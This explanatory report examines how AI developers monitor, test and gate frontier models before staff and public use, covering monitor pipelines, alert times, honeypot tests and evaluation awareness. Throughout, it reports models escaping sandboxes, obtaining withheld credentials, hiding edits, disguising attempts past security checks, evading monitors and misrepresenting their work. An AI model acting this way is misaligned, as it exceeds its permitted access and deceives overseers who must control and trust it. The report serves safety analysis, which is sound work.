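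Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that some specialists are debating whether to connect test sandboxes to the internet, which would reverse a generation of practice. Testers might then learn what a model can do in real conditions. Anthropic keeps the internet off by default but allows exceptions. If an outside test of an unreleased model needs the internet, the company works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt any run that leaves its permitted scope. Monitoring then has to provide some of the containment that network isolation otherwise would.

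### From cheap detectors to human reviewers

A monitor examines an agent's actions and, if possible, its chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. A careful automated review of everything would be expensive, so OpenAI uses several stages.

The first stage consists of small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity, the numbers its network computes as it produces text. They run on every token (a word or part of a word) and give only a rough warning. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind compares this kind of inspection to reading a person's emotions or thoughts from a brain scan, which overstates what a detector can reveal. If a detector finds something suspicious, OpenAI's system passes the case to more thorough automated investigators, which use more computing power.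 They examine the agent's actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards. They need the whole sequence because a theft can consist of steps that each look harmless.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting the activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* calls the pause a requirement, which is slightly stronger than OpenAI's wording.

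If both steps take the full time, an agent could continue for an hour after the system first detects it. That is a fast response for a human organisation, but an agent can issue commands every few seconds. OpenAI eventually wants automatic shutdown for severe cases. It also estimates that its current monitor would have caught the relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing how that incident had happened, so the result may not carry over to a new kind of misbehaviour.

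Monitoring also depends on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra controls this reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers asked Astra to perform certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the internal monitors. OpenAI found these weaknesses mostly by instructing the model to evade monitoring, and Astra violated restrictions less often than its predecessor in other tests. Still, the weaknesses make it riskier to rely on written reasoning alone, and make monitors that examine actions and internal activity more important.

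In April 2026, Anthropic described a similar sorting process for its own staff's use of Mythos Preview. An earlier Claude model reviewed a large sample of the agents' work. One of the two monitors, which read prompts as well as responses, flagged about 1 per cent of ordinary traffic. A second stage filtered out 95 per cent of those flags, which would leave about 500 per million exchanges. Another tool summarised and ranked the remaining flags, and about 30 summaries from this monitor reached a researcher each week. Across both monitors, researchers read around 50 full records a week.

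A process like this depends heavily on which incidents its later stages treat as important. In two incidents, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both, but neither reached a researcher through the system. Anthropic thinks the second stage probably passed over them because it focused on the pathways to catastrophe.

### Stopping an action or finding it later

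A monitor that runs live can block a harmful action before it happens, while a later review can only help staff find out what happened and repair the damage. Google DeepMind's *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) proposes delayed review for low-risk actions that staff can reverse, and live blocking for severe ones such as a major cyberattack.

Anthropic built a live monitor of this kind in the summer of 2026. It looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Because it acts before anyone investigates, a false alarm can ruin a test run. That matters little in an evaluation, but it would be more annoying for an employee halfway through a day's work, which may be one reason developers have used automatic blocking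 more sparingly outside tests.

If a model loses reward during reinforcement learning when a monitor flags it, the model could learn to avoid being flagged rather than to behave well. Anthropic modified the monitor for its training environments to avoid creating that incentive, but has not explained in detail how.

After-the-fact review is easier to fit into existing work, and it can cover a long record at once. Anthropic also has a statistical argument for it. Suppose a model has many good opportunities to misbehave and takes each one independently with the same probability. The chance that it misbehaves exactly once is highest when the average number of misbehaviours is one, and even then it is only about 37 per cent. Otherwise, the model either never misbehaves or does so at least twice, and repeated misbehaviour gives reviewers more than one chance to catch it.

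Anthropic acknowledges that the argument fails if the first act makes later ones less likely, for instance by changing the model's own instructions, and that it gives little reassurance when one act does lasting damage. Anthropic therefore relies on delayed review mainly for harms it can recover from.

Delayed review also works only if someone does it. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of the company's test incidents, in April 2026, went unnoticed for about three months, until the company reviewed its old records. When Anthropic then ran automated monitors over recent internal evaluations, it found that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, though none had compromised outside systems by doing so.

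### How much of the work do monitors see?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, raised this question before the breaches. In *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* (2025), he wrote that outsiders should assume a company cannot see all the ways its staff use its models unless the company specifically says otherwise. Companies were already using unreleased models to write security-critical code and to analyse the results of safety tests. Adler argued that a model doing this work might weaken the code meant to keep it inside the company's computers.

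At a minimum, Adler wanted companies to log all internal use of their most advanced models, analyse the logs for signs of scheming and follow up on worrying patterns. He expected they would soon need to cover all such use with real-time controls that could intervene in the most urgent cases. By the end of August 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had published enough for a rough comparison with these demands.

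| Activity | OpenAI before the July incident | OpenAI in late August 2026 | Anthropic in April 2026 | Anthropic in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use of agents | Most use of coding agents | All use of Astra-class models with tools | Most staff, with some sampling | Wider review after the fact, covering most agent use |
| Reinforcement learning | Many runs of the most advanced models | All runs with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Separate training monitors | A live monitor in higher-risk environments |
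| Evaluations | No monitoring of the tests behind the incident | All tests with tools, for the same models | Mostly logs for later investigation | Live blocking in internal hacking tests |

The largest change is in the bottom row. Both companies had concentrated their monitoring on staff use and training, which OpenAI considered its highest-risk work because models there combined advanced abilities with access to tools and sensitive systems. Test environments seemed safer because they had barriers. OpenAI now requires monitoring there too, which uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models. Anthropic likewise concluded that its earlier work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

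Much of what Adler asked for in 2025 exists on paper, but Anthropic had not met his minimum, which was a log and review of all internal use. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's own document, describes an agent that started several helper agents without the usual permission checks and outside the monitoring system. One of the helpers deleted a large number of jobs, and staff learned of the lapse from the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the lapse, but its after-the-fact monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use on sensitive clusters.

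Google's written framework leaves a different gap. It requires safeguards such as monitoring to reduce the risk from a model with advanced research abilities to an acceptable level before high-risk internal use or external release, but not before further development. A dangerous model still in training would need protection against theft, but not necessarily a monitor. Google says its actual measures may be stricter.

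Shah and Flynn measure a monitor's coverage, its recall (the share of misbehaviour it catches) and the time it takes to respond. A monitor that covers 90 per cent of activity and catches 80 per cent of the misbehaviour it sees will catch 72 per cent overall, provided that misbehaviour is no more common in the activity it doesn't cover. Anthropic made roughly that assumption about Mythos Preview, which it thought unlikely to take reliable advantage of the gaps, but a more capable model might work out where the gaps are.

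A monitor's recall, the share of real misbehaviour it catches, is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of that misbehaviour, so Anthropic has used artificial examples. One of its monitors flagged 96 per cent of the reasoning in a set of stealthy sabotage attempts, but only 72 per cent of single passages that a model wrote while playing a misaligned character. In some of the passages it missed, the model had considered a harmful action and then rejected it. Google DeepMind tried a prototype monitor on a million coding tasks and found that most of the flagged events came from misunderstanding or overeagerness rather than hostile intent. A monitor that looked only for hostile intent could therefore miss much of what goes wrong.

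## What must a model pass before more people get access?

Barriers and monitors limit the damage a model can do with the access it already has. Before giving it more access, a developer also needs evidence about the model itself. Some of this evidence is about behaviour, such as whether the model would steal, sabotage or lie if it had the chance. The rest is about how much harm the model could do if it tried or if a person told it to. Developers need both because a well-behaved model can still be dangerous if someone steals it.

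### Anthropic's 24-hour review

With earlier models, staff could connect even early snapshots to coding agents. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic worried a misaligned version might act against the company from inside its systems. In February 2026, Anthropic therefore held back the first usable version for 24 hours of behavioural tests.

Only a small testing group had access during that time. Anthropic also blocked the model from internal agent tools such as Claude Code, its coding agent, so staff could not yet use it to work on the company's systems. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick checks in parallel.

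The broadest check was a larger version of Anthropic's automated behavioural audit. In these audits, one AI model invents situations in which the tested model might misbehave and plays the user, while another model scores what happens. The team also ran a version that suppressed the tested model's evaluation awareness, its recognition that it is probably in a test, by altering the internal activity associated with that recognition while the model runs. If a model behaves worse in this version, its good behaviour in the ordinary audit may have depended on that awareness.

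Three checks looked for abilities or behavior that would help a model deceive its developer. One covered evading safeguards, such as by finishing a secret side task without alerting a monitor. Another looked for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. A third measured how much the model could work out in a single pass through its network, without writing down any reasoning. A model that is good at this could plan without leaving any text for a monitor to read.

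The team also ran the model on a week of prompts that staff had given to coding agents, and monitors reviewed the results. The team reviewed the model's recent behaviour in reinforcement learning as well. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys, the master keys on which other protections depend.

The model refused to help with either theft, even under pressure. In one case it received malicious instructions and told the user about them instead of following them. The team found no evidence of a consistent hidden goal. But the model was clearly better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without a monitor flagging them. It was also better at reasoning without writing its reasoning out, which made hidden planning more plausible. It sometimes misrepresented its work, for example by claiming steps it had not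 carried out or submitting mathematical proofs it knew to be wrong.

The team made a single recommendation, to go ahead, and research leaders reviewed it before Anthropic lifted the block. Anthropic's account gives no pass mark for any of the checks, so outsiders can't tell what result would have kept the model back. In effect, the company accepted the model's greater ability to deceive because it saw no sign that the model had a motive to use that ability. Anthropic calls the review a coarse check on the most acute risks, and it found the most worrying behaviour only later, while monitoring staff use of the model.

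### Reviews of later Claude models

Anthropic said it would repeat the review for future models. It planned to rehearse the tests on an earlier snapshot and to run more tests inside the software its agents actually use. The system cards for Mythos 5 (June) and Opus 5 (July) have no section on such a review, so it is unclear whether Anthropic repeated it, and in what form.

Staff used snapshots of both models before release, while monitors checked internal traffic. Pilot users sent Anthropic more reports of earlier versions of Mythos 5 breaking their explicit limits than of later versions doing so. So some people used the model before Anthropic had reduced this fault.

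The tests became more realistic, as Anthropic had intended. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran about 3,200 audit sessions based on about 1,600 scenarios. In some, the model used Claude Code on a real but isolated computer, which could hold copies of the company's internal code. Another 163 scenarios started from real sessions that offered an especially good opportunity to subvert Anthropic or its safety work. Anthropic tested continuously during post-training but presents the audit as part of an overall assessment of the model, not as a condition of staff access.

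Before publishing the Opus 5 assessment, Anthropic also had another model, Mythos 5, review the draft. It gave Mythos 5 access to many internal Slack channels and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. Mythos 5 judged the draft honest but identified two main shortfalls. The draft did not cover how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, and it understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and then retracted them. Anthropic revised the draft in response. Mythos 5 could compare the draft with internal discussions that outsiders never see, but it isn't an independent reviewer because it comes from the same company.

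### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

Behavioural tests reveal little about what a malicious employee could do with an obedient model. To address that risk, developers set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they require stronger safeguards.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with potentially catastrophic results. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whose expertise a well-resourced team would need to develop a new kind of weapon.

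Nobody can run the real experiment, so it is hard to prove that a model has crossed either threshold. Anthropic therefore treats its recent models as having reached the lower one and applies the matching protections, without claiming to be certain. If it is wrong, some users face unnecessary restrictions, but waiting for proof could leave a dangerous model without those protections.

A threshold for automated AI research is harder to use as a condition for wider access. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI automation dramatically speeds up the company's progress, for example by fitting two years of progress into one. Anthropic used to rule this out with a set of research tasks, such as making a small language model train faster. If a model failed them, it probably lacked the necessary skills.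 By June, Mythos 5 had passed the highest mark based on human performance on every task except writing a compiler, where it scored 85.3 per cent against a mark of 90.

Anthropic now gives most weight to its own employees' experience. They used Mythos 5 extensively in their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones. This is probably better evidence than a set of short tasks, but Anthropic can collect it only after employees have the model. The threshold can therefore guide decisions about release or later safeguards, but it can't protect the company during the first weeks of staff use.

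A company may also restrict a model when no threshold requires it. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public mainly because of its hacking skills, and says its formal safety policy did not require this.

### How OpenAI assessed Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, does include a threshold for hacking skills. A model is Critical, the level above High, if it meets either of two conditions:

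- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can invent and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on a hardened target from beginning to end when given only a general goal.

"Hardened" means deliberately strengthened against attack. Zero-days are previously unknown flaws, so called because the people responsible for the software have had no days to fix them.

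On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, and the results were preliminary. OpenAI had rated its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only as High.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the fuller evidence on 1 September, including a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. As Anthropic describes the benchmark, testers give a model a vulnerable version of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw. Automatic checks record how many of 16 stages the model reaches, from causing a crash to running arbitrary code. In Anthropic's runs, Mythos 5 scored 78 per cent of the available points and Opus 5 scored 70. The two companies may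 have set up the test differently, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

OpenAI questioned the perfect score because Astra might have seen information about these flaws during training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra succeeded in running its own code far more often than Sol did, and produced much less text. It also found two zero-days and used them in an attack. OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers.

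In assessments led by human experts, Astra attacked a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Its browser attack started when the browser opened a web file, escaped the browser's sandbox, and ran commands on the computer. On the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

This is strong evidence of skill, but outsiders can't use it to check every part of the definition. The published examples involve only a few pieces of software, whereas the first condition requires "many" critical systems. Experts also led some of the work, and OpenAI does not say how much they contributed. Still, if OpenAI was wrong to call Astra Critical, the mistake made its controls stricter than its policy required.

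OpenAI made more internal changes after the preliminary finding than after the confirmed one. On 7 August, it introduced stricter controls, paused work that did not meet them, began monitoring all Astra agents and increased testing of its safeguards. If it had waited for the formal designation, a possibly Critical model would have remained under the old controls for another 25 days.

Most of these internal measures were already in place by 1 September. The designation required stronger safeguards both during development and before release, and OpenAI judged that Astra's were good enough for release under its policy. In tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Because Astra did not refuse the rest, OpenAI also relied on separate detection software and restricted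 who could use the model for advanced security work. The rollout began on 3 September, but only a small group of testers was to get the advanced security functions at first.

OpenAI set different requirements for training. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, it held back a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra while it set higher safety and security standards for the training environment. It restarted the run on 28 August, once these standards were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. The requirements mainly concerned whether the environment was secure enough for the model, because a model still in training will change before anyone finishes assessing it.

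### Can a test show that a model will hold back?

Astra's hacking skills made it more important that the model stayed within limits. OpenAI tested this in two ways, each time putting an obstacle in front of the model and recording what it did next.

The first test used office-style tasks and an automatic reviewer that could refuse an agent's proposed action. Each trial began just after a refusal. The model passed if it stopped or looked for a safer method. It failed if it retried a similar command or got around the reviewer by exploiting a weakness in its settings. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

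For the other test, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark its agents were working on when they attacked Hugging Face. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Testers simulated the benchmark's surroundings and added honeypots, tempting targets that a well-behaved model should leave alone. They told the model to develop exploits, but not against the surrounding security systems. The usual safeguards recorded the model's actions without blocking them, so the result depended on its own behaviour.

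Sol went for the forbidden targets in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra did so in none. Astra also solved some of the tasks legitimately, so it had not simply refused all hacking.

The difference between the models is unlikely to be luck. If Astra made attempts as often as Sol, in 56 per cent of tests, the chance of seeing none in only ten independent tests would be 0.44¹⁰, or about 1 in 3,700. The difference is good evidence that OpenAI had greatly reduced the behaviour in this setting.

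A test series with no forbidden attempts is weak evidence that the true rate is zero. Suppose a model makes a forbidden attempt with probability *p* in each test. The chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper limit on *p* of roughly 3/*n*, the highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean result. After 100 clean tests the limit is about 3 per cent, and after 1,000 it is about 0.3 per cent. A model with a 0.3 per cent rate would still make around 30 attempts in 10,000 runs. OpenAI's announcement gives the percentages but not the number of tests, so readers can't work out the limit for Astra.

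More tests would lower that limit only for situations like the ones tested. OpenAI designed the honeypots after an incident it already understood, and it had trained Astra to respect safety restrictions more reliably. A model can learn to avoid a familiar trap and still overstep in a task where the boundary is less obvious. It might also recognise the trap as a test. The score counts attempts to reach the targets, which testers can see regardless of what the model writes, but they can't tell from a clean score why the model made no attempts. Its written reasoning might help, though OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there.

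OpenAI also ran both models in a broader simulation, using more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol, a clear improvement, though it still received some. These tasks were much closer to what employees ask for than a set of nearly impossible hacking exercises. If the monitor relied partly on written reasoning, some of the fall could also be due to Astra revealing less in that reasoning.

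I would give the Codex figure more weight than the honeypot result when deciding on staff use, and less when deciding on hacking tests.

### How much developers disclose about gates for staff use

Anthropic's description of its 24-hour review is unusually detailed. On 3 September OpenAI announced that it had added "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for Astra and similar models. "Blocking" implies that staff cannot use a model until its evaluation is complete. OpenAI's overview does not specify the tests, the results a model needs, or how long the process takes, so it is unclear whether the honeypot and Codex tests are included.

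Google's framework, with its requirement of acceptable risk before high-risk internal use, sets the result but leaves open which tests will demonstrate it.

| Developer | What happens before staff use | What the developer has published about it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For Mythos Preview, a 24-hour block on agent tools while specialists ran behavioural tests | Most of the checks, the main findings and the weaknesses, but no pass marks |
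| OpenAI | For Astra and similar models, an alignment evaluation that blocks internal use | That the process exists |
| Google | For models with advanced research abilities, safeguards that make the risk of high-risk internal use acceptable | The general requirement |

The table compares what companies have published, and their actual checks may be stricter. Anthropic's entry describes what the company did for one model, while Google's describes a standing rule. A standing rule makes it harder for staff to skip a check when they are in a hurry, but a detailed account of one review gives outsiders more to criticise.

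### What outside testers get to see

Outside testers can challenge the company's judgement if they have enough access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this into access to the model, information about it, and time to work.

With black-box access, testers can send the model prompts and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, testers can examine all the internal activity and train the model further, which may reveal abilities that don't appear with ordinary prompts. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for significant increases in ability, and white-box access for the largest increases or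 when a decision to deploy depends on the results.

Testers often get only black-box access, little technical information, and days rather than weeks for testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the testing periods that companies and testers have made public. An AI model researched the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so the figures are best treated as a guide.

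| Model and release date | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
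| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days |

The list shows no steady trend towards longer tests, but it may not be typical because many companies never disclose their testing periods. All the periods listed are shorter than the 20 working days given as appropriate for most serious risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI announced its plans for outside testing of Astra's abilities on Friday 7 August and released the model on 3 September. Testers who started on Monday 10 August would have had 18 weekdays before the release.

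Testers may not have enough time to reach a conclusion. Apollo Research received its first snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release. According to miclchen, Apollo gave no formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

METR concluded, based partly on extra information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The evaluation ran a snapshot of the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, through the same kind of interface that customers' software uses. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before, so the tasks were not hard enough to establish the limits of its ability. In a passage quoted in Anthropic's system card, METR said that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more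 information from the developer.

Charnock and colleagues give several reasons for companies to limit outside testers' access. Testers could leak trade secrets, work out details of a model's design from its word probabilities, or misuse a version without safeguards, and supervising them takes staff time. The researchers think companies can manage these risks with temporary accounts, restricted interfaces and secure rooms. They add that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often invite outside testers when no law requires it. That argument is weaker for deep access, because a company's willingness to let testers prompt a model for a week doesn't show that it would benefit from letting them examine the weights.

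The tester's computers can also be a weak point, as Anthropic learned from its misconfigured hacking tests. In August, OpenAI said it would recommend security controls to testing partners for their riskier work. With more outside testing, a developer therefore has to contain the model in more places.

Most of the published testing periods lead up to a model's public release, when staff may already have been using it for weeks. Anthropic's own specialists carried out the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, and the company has not described any outside test that had to finish before staff use began. The independent organisations that OpenAI is bringing into its labs could start earlier, while a model is still in training.

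## What does isolated testing miss?

Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared only after the 24-hour review, while staff were using the model for ordinary work under monitoring. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents. When the company first gave staff access, it did not know how much risk these early versions posed.

### Mythos Preview in staff use

Nearly all the incidents, including the most severe, involved early versions of the model. In several cases, the model obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, such as those for messaging services. In another case, it edited files without permission and kept its changes out of the edit history. It also came across the answer to an estimation problem in records it had been told were off limits. It submitted the answer without saying where it came from, and widened the margin of error so the result would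 not look suspiciously exact.

Anthropic used after-the-fact monitoring to roughly estimate the rates of several kinds of misbehaviour. These rates are upper limits measured per response, and a long job can contain a great many responses.

| Behaviour | Example | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Getting around a restriction to finish the user's task | Searching for Slack credentials after receiving none | Under 0.01% |
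| Starting helper agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Automatically approving a helper's request for permission | Under 0.01% |
| Exposing confidential material | Showing colleagues internal information on a web page that outsiders could open | Under 0.0002% |
| Clear dishonesty | Planting a flaw in software inside a sandbox, then reporting it as an existing flaw | Under 0.0002% |

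The model's attempts to get around restrictions were never subtle and often failed. It made them most often when it lacked access the task required, or when an outage or a software bug stopped it from working. Such obstacles arise unplanned in any large company, but a tester has to think of them first.

Anthropic gives several reasons why the review missed the worst behaviour. The long sessions that worried the company most are hard to imitate in tests. Many of the worst behaviours are rare, so testers need many records to see them. The small test group couldn't provide as much variety as the whole staff, and the 24-hour limit encouraged specialists to look for the most blatant failures. Longer sessions and more records are mainly a matter of time and money. The lack of variety is harder to fix because the review kept the group small on purpose.

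Some warning signs had already appeared during training. In about 0.05 per cent of training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions and download material that would shorten its task, and in about 0.01 per cent it succeeded. Anthropic noticed loosely similar behaviour at the time but could not tell whether it would carry over to real work. Staff use showed what this already known tendency could lead to once the model could reach real accounts and other people's computing jobs.

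Small pilots with outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents of this kind. A few real users can evidently miss the same rare faults that isolated testing misses.

### How many trials reveal a rare fault?

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, for example, 2,000 trials give

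1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18,

or an 18 per cent chance. The number of trials needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the behaviour.

| True rate | Chance of at least one case in 2,000 trials | Trials needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 86% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18% | About 30,000 |
| 2 in 1,000,000 | 0.4% | About 1.5 million |

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that the model misbehaves as often in tests as in real use, and that reviewers recognise every case of misbehaviour. If they recognise only 72 per cent, the number of trials needed rises from 30,000 to about 42,000.

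Anthropic's main behavioural audit of Mythos Preview consisted of 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenarios. If each session counts as one trial, the audit had about a 21 per cent chance of catching a behaviour that occurs at a rate of 1 in 10,000. This estimate is probably too low, because the published rates are per response and a session contains many responses. If each session had 20 responses, a figure chosen only for illustration, the audit would cover 46,000 responses and the chance would rise to about 99 per cent. Many of the scenarios also tempt the model to misbehave, which should produce more cases than routine work does. However, responses in the same session share the same circumstances, so they provide less information than independent trials would.

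The main problem may be that testers don't create the conditions that trigger a behaviour, rather than that they run too few trials. For example, a model might lack a permission it needs in 1 task in 1,000, and overstep in 1 in 10 of those tasks but never otherwise. Its overall rate would be 1 in 10,000, but a tester who always supplies the right permissions could run a million tasks without seeing a case. A tester who withholds the permission would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one within 29 trials. Staff use is valuable partly because it reveals triggers like this, which testers can then easily reproduce in a sandbox.

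Tests can miss even common faults. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some practice tasks had a login screen but gave the model no password, which accidentally rewarded it for guessing. When the company built a separate test with the same obstacle, every released Claude model it tried guessed at passwords in every trial. A single trial would have revealed this behavior if anyone had thought to run it. Anthropic had checked the practice tasks for such shortcuts, but it used older models that weren't capable enough to find some of them.

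In the same system card, from September 2026, Anthropic accepts that some behaviours are so rare that no feasible number of audit sessions could characterise them well. It regards this as an inherent limitation of behavioural tests. Its audit also has limited coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together, though more work could improve this.

Running many trials sometimes helps. An outside partner ran thousands of trials of Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1 with extra safeguards, and in one of them the model read files outside its sandbox. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity because the models did not hide what they did and changed nothing outside the test.

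### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI had a similar experience with a model that it had trained to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which is well known in geometry, and a limited number of staff were using it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes failures that the company's existing tests had missed. When a sandbox blocked the model, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models had given up and returned to the user.

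In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. To follow the contest's instructions, the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then published the result. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

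In another case, the model found that other systems had solved the problem it was working on and tried to retrieve their private solutions. When a security check blocked it, the model disguised its next attempt and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was no longer enough.

After incidents like these, OpenAI paused staff access and made four changes:

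- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, which helped it stay within them.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can pause it until the user has looked at what happened.
- It made the model's actions, and the monitor's interventions, easier for users to inspect.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of the internal situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged all the misbehaviour they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model explored other computers for no good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into some belonging to its user's colleagues. In another, it issued a command to stop every program it had permission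 to stop on its machine, but the command timed out.

OpenAI then restored limited access, and by 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. That record does not include the company's hacking evaluations, which ran without monitoring and led to the July break-in at Hugging Face.

The replay is useful evidence that the new monitor recognises failures like the old ones. It is weaker evidence about new kinds of failure, since OpenAI chose situations it already knew about. The model does not always act the same way when rerun, and OpenAI could not reconstruct the situations perfectly, so some of the change may be due to chance. The result also combines how often the model tries to misbehave with how often the safeguards catch it.

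The contest entry came from an internal evaluation, although OpenAI presents these events as a lesson from staff use. That evaluation differed from earlier tests in the length of the session and the model's persistence. A longer test in a better-sealed sandbox might have revealed the same persistence without anything being published.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A test can also mislead if the model recognises it. Anthropic looked for this in Mythos Preview with a tool that turns the model's internal activity into short written descriptions. Anthropic found evidence in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests that the model had privately considered that it might be in a test. In one transcript, the model played a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace and a user tried to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and wrote about nuclear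 proliferation, while the descriptions referred to a safety evaluation.

Counting individual responses gives a lower figure. Anthropic found evaluation awareness in 7.6 per cent of the audit's responses, usually without any mention of it in the text, and unclear signs in another 9.4 per cent. Among about 2,700 responses from real staff sessions, it found seven, or roughly 0.3 per cent, in which the model mistook real work for a test.

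This weakens a clean result because the model may behave well only when it suspects a test. In the worst case, testers would learn nothing about how the model behaves at work from the 29 per cent of transcripts with signs of awareness. If those transcripts were a random selection, testers could still learn from about 1,630 of 2,300 clean sessions, and the highest rate of misbehaviour compatible with the results would rise only from about 0.13 to 0.18 per cent.

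But this awareness was especially common when a scenario threatened the model with shutdown, gave it a lot of autonomy in a high-stakes situation, or let it discover something unethical during a routine task. If a model recognises nearly every test of one kind, those tests provide little evidence about the behaviour they target, however many sessions the whole audit contains. However, Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's scores on these scenarios and on others.

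To find out whether awareness of being tested affected behaviour, researchers suppressed the related internal activity in an early version of the model and repeated the audit. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with suppression, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it. This is fairly good evidence that the model's good behaviour was not entirely an act for its testers. However, stronger suppression made the model's output break down, so the researchers may not have removed the awareness completely.

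The problem may grow with later models. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without saying so. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed that this was not yet distorting the results much, but predicted that later Opus models would get better at telling the difference and mention it less. Sonnet 5, from another line of Claude models, fits only half of that prediction. Anthropic reports that the model's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, but that it mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did. The effects on its behaviour have been modest so far.

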